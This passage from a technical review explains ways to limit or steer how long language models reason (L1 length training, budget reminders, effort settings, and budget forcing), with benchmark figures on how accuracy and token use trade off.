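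L1 kept to its length budget less precisely on subjects outside its training. The average error was 21% on science and law-school admission questions and 41% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The largest misses on MMLU came at high budgets, where the questions gave the model little to reason about. Another 500 training steps reduced these errors to 11% and 24%, and the root mean square error on mathematics to 10%, but slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths.

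Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with the enforced cut-off from *s1*, applied to the model that L1 was trained from. With limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate. The cut-off often interrupted the reasoning partway, while L1 had been trained to finish within short lengths.

Length training still lowered accuracy on hard problems. On AIME 2025, the original model scored 27.3%, L1-Exact 22.5% and L1-Max 21.5%. Some of that loss comes from training with a 4,000-token maximum, because a version trained with the same maximum but no length reward scored 25.4%.

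A short token budget can reduce how much a model checks its work. In one published example, L1-Exact had to add 104,976 and 186,624 near the end of a problem about complex numbers. When asked for 512 tokens, it wrote 391,600 instead of 291,600 and gave a wrong final answer. When asked for 3,600, it got the sum right and checked the square root that followed. Across L1's outputs, words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent at 4,096 tokens as at 512.

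A length penalty can also lower accuracy on some problems while barely changing overall accuracy. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports on a four-billion-parameter model trained with a penalty that began at 512 tokens. Its traces averaged 511 tokens, compared with 1,186 for a version without the penalty. The two versions had almost the same default accuracy, 74.6% and 74.5%, but on decisions that needed a lot of computation, the penalized model scored 52.9% and the other 61.7%.

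L1's method has been harder to apply to a larger model. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same reward to train QwQ-32B. To make the task easier to learn, they chose each requested length from a short list, up to 4,000 tokens in one run and 10,000 in another. The model improved at mathematics and programming, but its length errors fell much more slowly than in their trials with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. By the end of both runs, it had still not learned to keep strictly to a budget. Jaghouar and colleagues could not tell whether a heavier length penalty would have helped.

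### Reminders of the remaining budget

L1 gets its budget once, at the start. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *BudgetThinker* that a model also needs reminders while it reasons. Their software inserts eight special tokens at equal intervals, each showing how much of the budget is left. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, it inserts one every 250 tokens, so the model does not have to count.

They trained two distilled DeepSeek models, first on 41,000 solutions with the reminders already in place and then with reinforcement learning. The reward combined correctness and format with a length term:

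length reward = max(1 − γ × ((B − m) / B)², 0)

B is the budget and m is the output length. The penalty factor γ is 1 for outputs within the budget and 16 for outputs over it. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an output of 1,500 tokens scores 0.94 and an output of 2,500 tokens scores 0.

These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500:

| Budget | Outputs that ended within it | Accuracy |
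|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| 4,000 | 95.4% | 84.8% |
| 6,000 | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 97.2% | 87.4% |

The 2,000-token result is the best evidence of compliance, because many outputs would fit the looser budgets anyway. That limit is tight for this model, since its default outputs averaged more than 2,000 tokens even on GSM8K in Hong and colleagues' tests. The accuracy figures reflect enforcement as well as the training and reminders, because the software cut off any output that reached the budget and prompted for a final answer.

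The reminders seem to help, as a version trained without them was less accurate. A reminder every 250 tokens worked better than one every 50. On AIME 2024, the whole method made little difference. With 2,000 tokens, the trained model solved 16.3% of problems and the original solved 14.8%. With 10,000 tokens, both solved 28.9%.

Without a length reward, reminders were not enough to keep s1 within its limit, and it overran its own step countdown. Some models write such reminders themselves. For example, a prompt for Seed-OSS in *HRBench* (2026) includes a sample note in which the model records that it has used 200 tokens and has 800 left.

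### Switches that are themselves prompt text

The effort setting for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models is a line in the system message, such as "Reasoning: low". According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the models to support low, medium and high levels, and raising the level makes the average chain of thought longer. Like "be concise", the line is text in the prompt, but training has linked it to a typical amount of reasoning.

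Lowering the effort setting can shorten reasoning considerably. In *BiasTrace* (2026), which studies biased answers, gpt-oss-120b averaged 86 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. The median at low effort was zero, so at least half of the responses had no reasoning. *Medmarks* (2026) found that higher effort can also improve answers on medical tests.

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that can be turned on or off, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes for Qwen3-32B. One way to turn it off is to end the user message with "/no_think", as in an example from *Reasoning effort*, a guide by Doubleword, a company that hosts open models. The response may still contain an empty reasoning block. The command removes the reasoning trace instead of shortening it, so it is a poor substitute for "be brief" on problems that need some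 reasoning.

### How providers describe effort settings

Commercial effort settings offer levels instead of exact lengths. OpenAI says its setting "guides the model on how much to think". The available levels depend on the model and can range from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max". Lower levels favour speed and fewer tokens, but OpenAI does not give a token count for any level.

Anthropic's *Effort* describes a similar trade-off between thoroughness and token use. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort controls how much work Claude does on a request overall, not only how much it thinks. At a low effort level, Claude might skip a file or not run the tests when it works as a programming agent. A developer who lowers effort only to shorten the reasoning may lose some of that work too.

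Anthropic has also moved away from numeric thinking budgets. With its adaptive thinking feature, the model decides for each request whether to think and how much, and developers can guide it with an effort level. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, the guide for Claude on Amazon's cloud service, says this performs better than a fixed budget. Claude Fable 5 no longer offers the numeric option, and Anthropic's system rejects requests that contain an explicit thinking budget, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, documentation for software that connects to many providers.

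On OpenAI models, as on Claude, changing the effort level partway through a conversation makes the cached start of the prompt unusable, according to LangChain's developer reference page *reasoning effort*. With GPT-6, developers can avoid this by attaching the new effort level to a later message.

### How budget forcing works

Budget forcing, the cut-off method that Muennighoff and colleagues introduced with s1, works as follows:

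1. The model starts reasoning as usual, and software counts the tokens.
2. If the model ends its reasoning before the limit, the software does nothing.
3. If the model reaches the limit first, the software adds the marker that ends the reasoning trace. It can also add "Final Answer:".
4. The model continues from that text and gives the best answer it has.

The method keeps every trace within the limit because the model does not control when the reasoning ends. The added text may need adjusting for each model. *ThinkPrune* (2025) uses a bold "Final Answer" heading for a distilled DeepSeek model because that model usually opens its final summary that way.

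Budget forcing can also lengthen reasoning. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds "Wait". In one example, s1 had counted two r's in "raspberry", and the added word led it to recount and find three. On AIME 2024, lengthening the reasoning this way raised s1's accuracy from 50% to 57% before the gains levelled off.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried generating whole traces repeatedly until one was short enough. For a limit of 3,500 tokens on AIME 2024, this took an average of 655 attempts per sample, so it would use far more compute than it saved. The model could, however, occasionally produce traces that short without a cut-off. Accuracy was higher under tighter limits, probably because short traces tended to come from attempts that took a correct approach from the start.

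### Cut-offs on programming tasks

Twist and colleagues applied budget forcing to the seven models that had responded unevenly to brevity prompts. They tried reasoning limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens, in steps of 4,000, and left the rest of the 32,000-token allowance for the program.

Models that often failed to finish reasoning improved the most. With a moderate limit, CodeReason-7B's average accuracy rose by almost 20 percentage points, and its average output fell from about 20,000 tokens to 13,000. Most unfinished traces were stuck in loops, so ending them early discarded little useful reasoning and gave the model a chance to write some code.

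Llama-R1-8B's average output fell from about 15,000 tokens to 7,900. The total number of tokens it generated, divided by the number of correct answers, fell much further, from roughly 300,000 to 61,000. This ratio falls when outputs get shorter and when more of them are correct.

Twist and colleagues calculated tokens per correct answer separately for each of the six benchmark settings, then averaged the results to get 300,000. A setting with very few correct answers can dominate that average because its number of tokens per correct answer is so high. Dividing the model's average of 15,000 tokens by its average accuracy of about 29% gives only about 52,000 tokens per correct answer. A user with an ordinary mix of tasks would therefore not see the fivefold improvement, and the halving of output length is a better guide to the saving in tokens.

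The other models gained less. Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B were all more accurate than with unrestricted reasoning, while the two larger Qwen models matched or slightly exceeded their usual accuracy. OpenReason-7B did best on average with a limit of zero, which means no reasoning at all.

### The costs of a cut-off

Budget forcing requires access to the generation process, because the software has to add text to an unfinished output and let the model continue. Anyone running an open model can do this. Commercial services usually offer only a cap on total output, which stops the response without prompting for an answer. If the cap is too low, the user can pay for a long reasoning trace and get no answer. Anthropic's *migration guide* suggests starting with a cap of at least 64,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels. The effort setting influences how much the model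 writes, and the cap guards against runaway output.

Someone also has to choose the limit. Twist and colleagues picked the best limit for each model after seeing the results, so their gains show what a well-chosen limit could achieve, and a user's first guess may not match them. The best limit varied by task. On short questions about what a function does, the Qwen models got most of the benefit of reasoning within the first few thousand tokens, but on competition programming, several models kept improving at much higher limits.

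A poorly chosen limit can remove most of the benefit of reasoning. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark that tests how teams of models cooperate when they have different information, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes without thinking, 30.6% with a 4,096-token cap and 59.7% with no cap. Compared with no thinking, the capped version ran out of time in 41 episodes instead of 75, but took a wrong action in 109 instead of 97.

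Cutting off reasoning before it is finished also costs more accuracy than training a model to write a shorter solution. Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlCoT*, compared prompts, truncation and their own training method on ordinary models. They trained the models on solutions of different lengths, each labelled with its approximate token count. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500:

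| Method | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 575 | 71.2% |
| Length prompt, strongest setting | 514 | 71.0% |
| Truncation, strongest setting | 438 | 46.0% |
| Trained on budgets, mildest setting | 429 | 68.8% |
| Trained on budgets, strongest setting | 226 | 58.0% |

At about 430 tokens, the trained model was almost 23 points more accurate than the truncated one. The prompt preserved accuracy but shortened the output by only 11%. The trained model still lost 13 points of accuracy when it wrote 226 tokens. This model does not write long reasoning traces, so the exact figures may not apply to reasoning models. However, L1 had a similar advantage over an enforced cut-off at short lengths.
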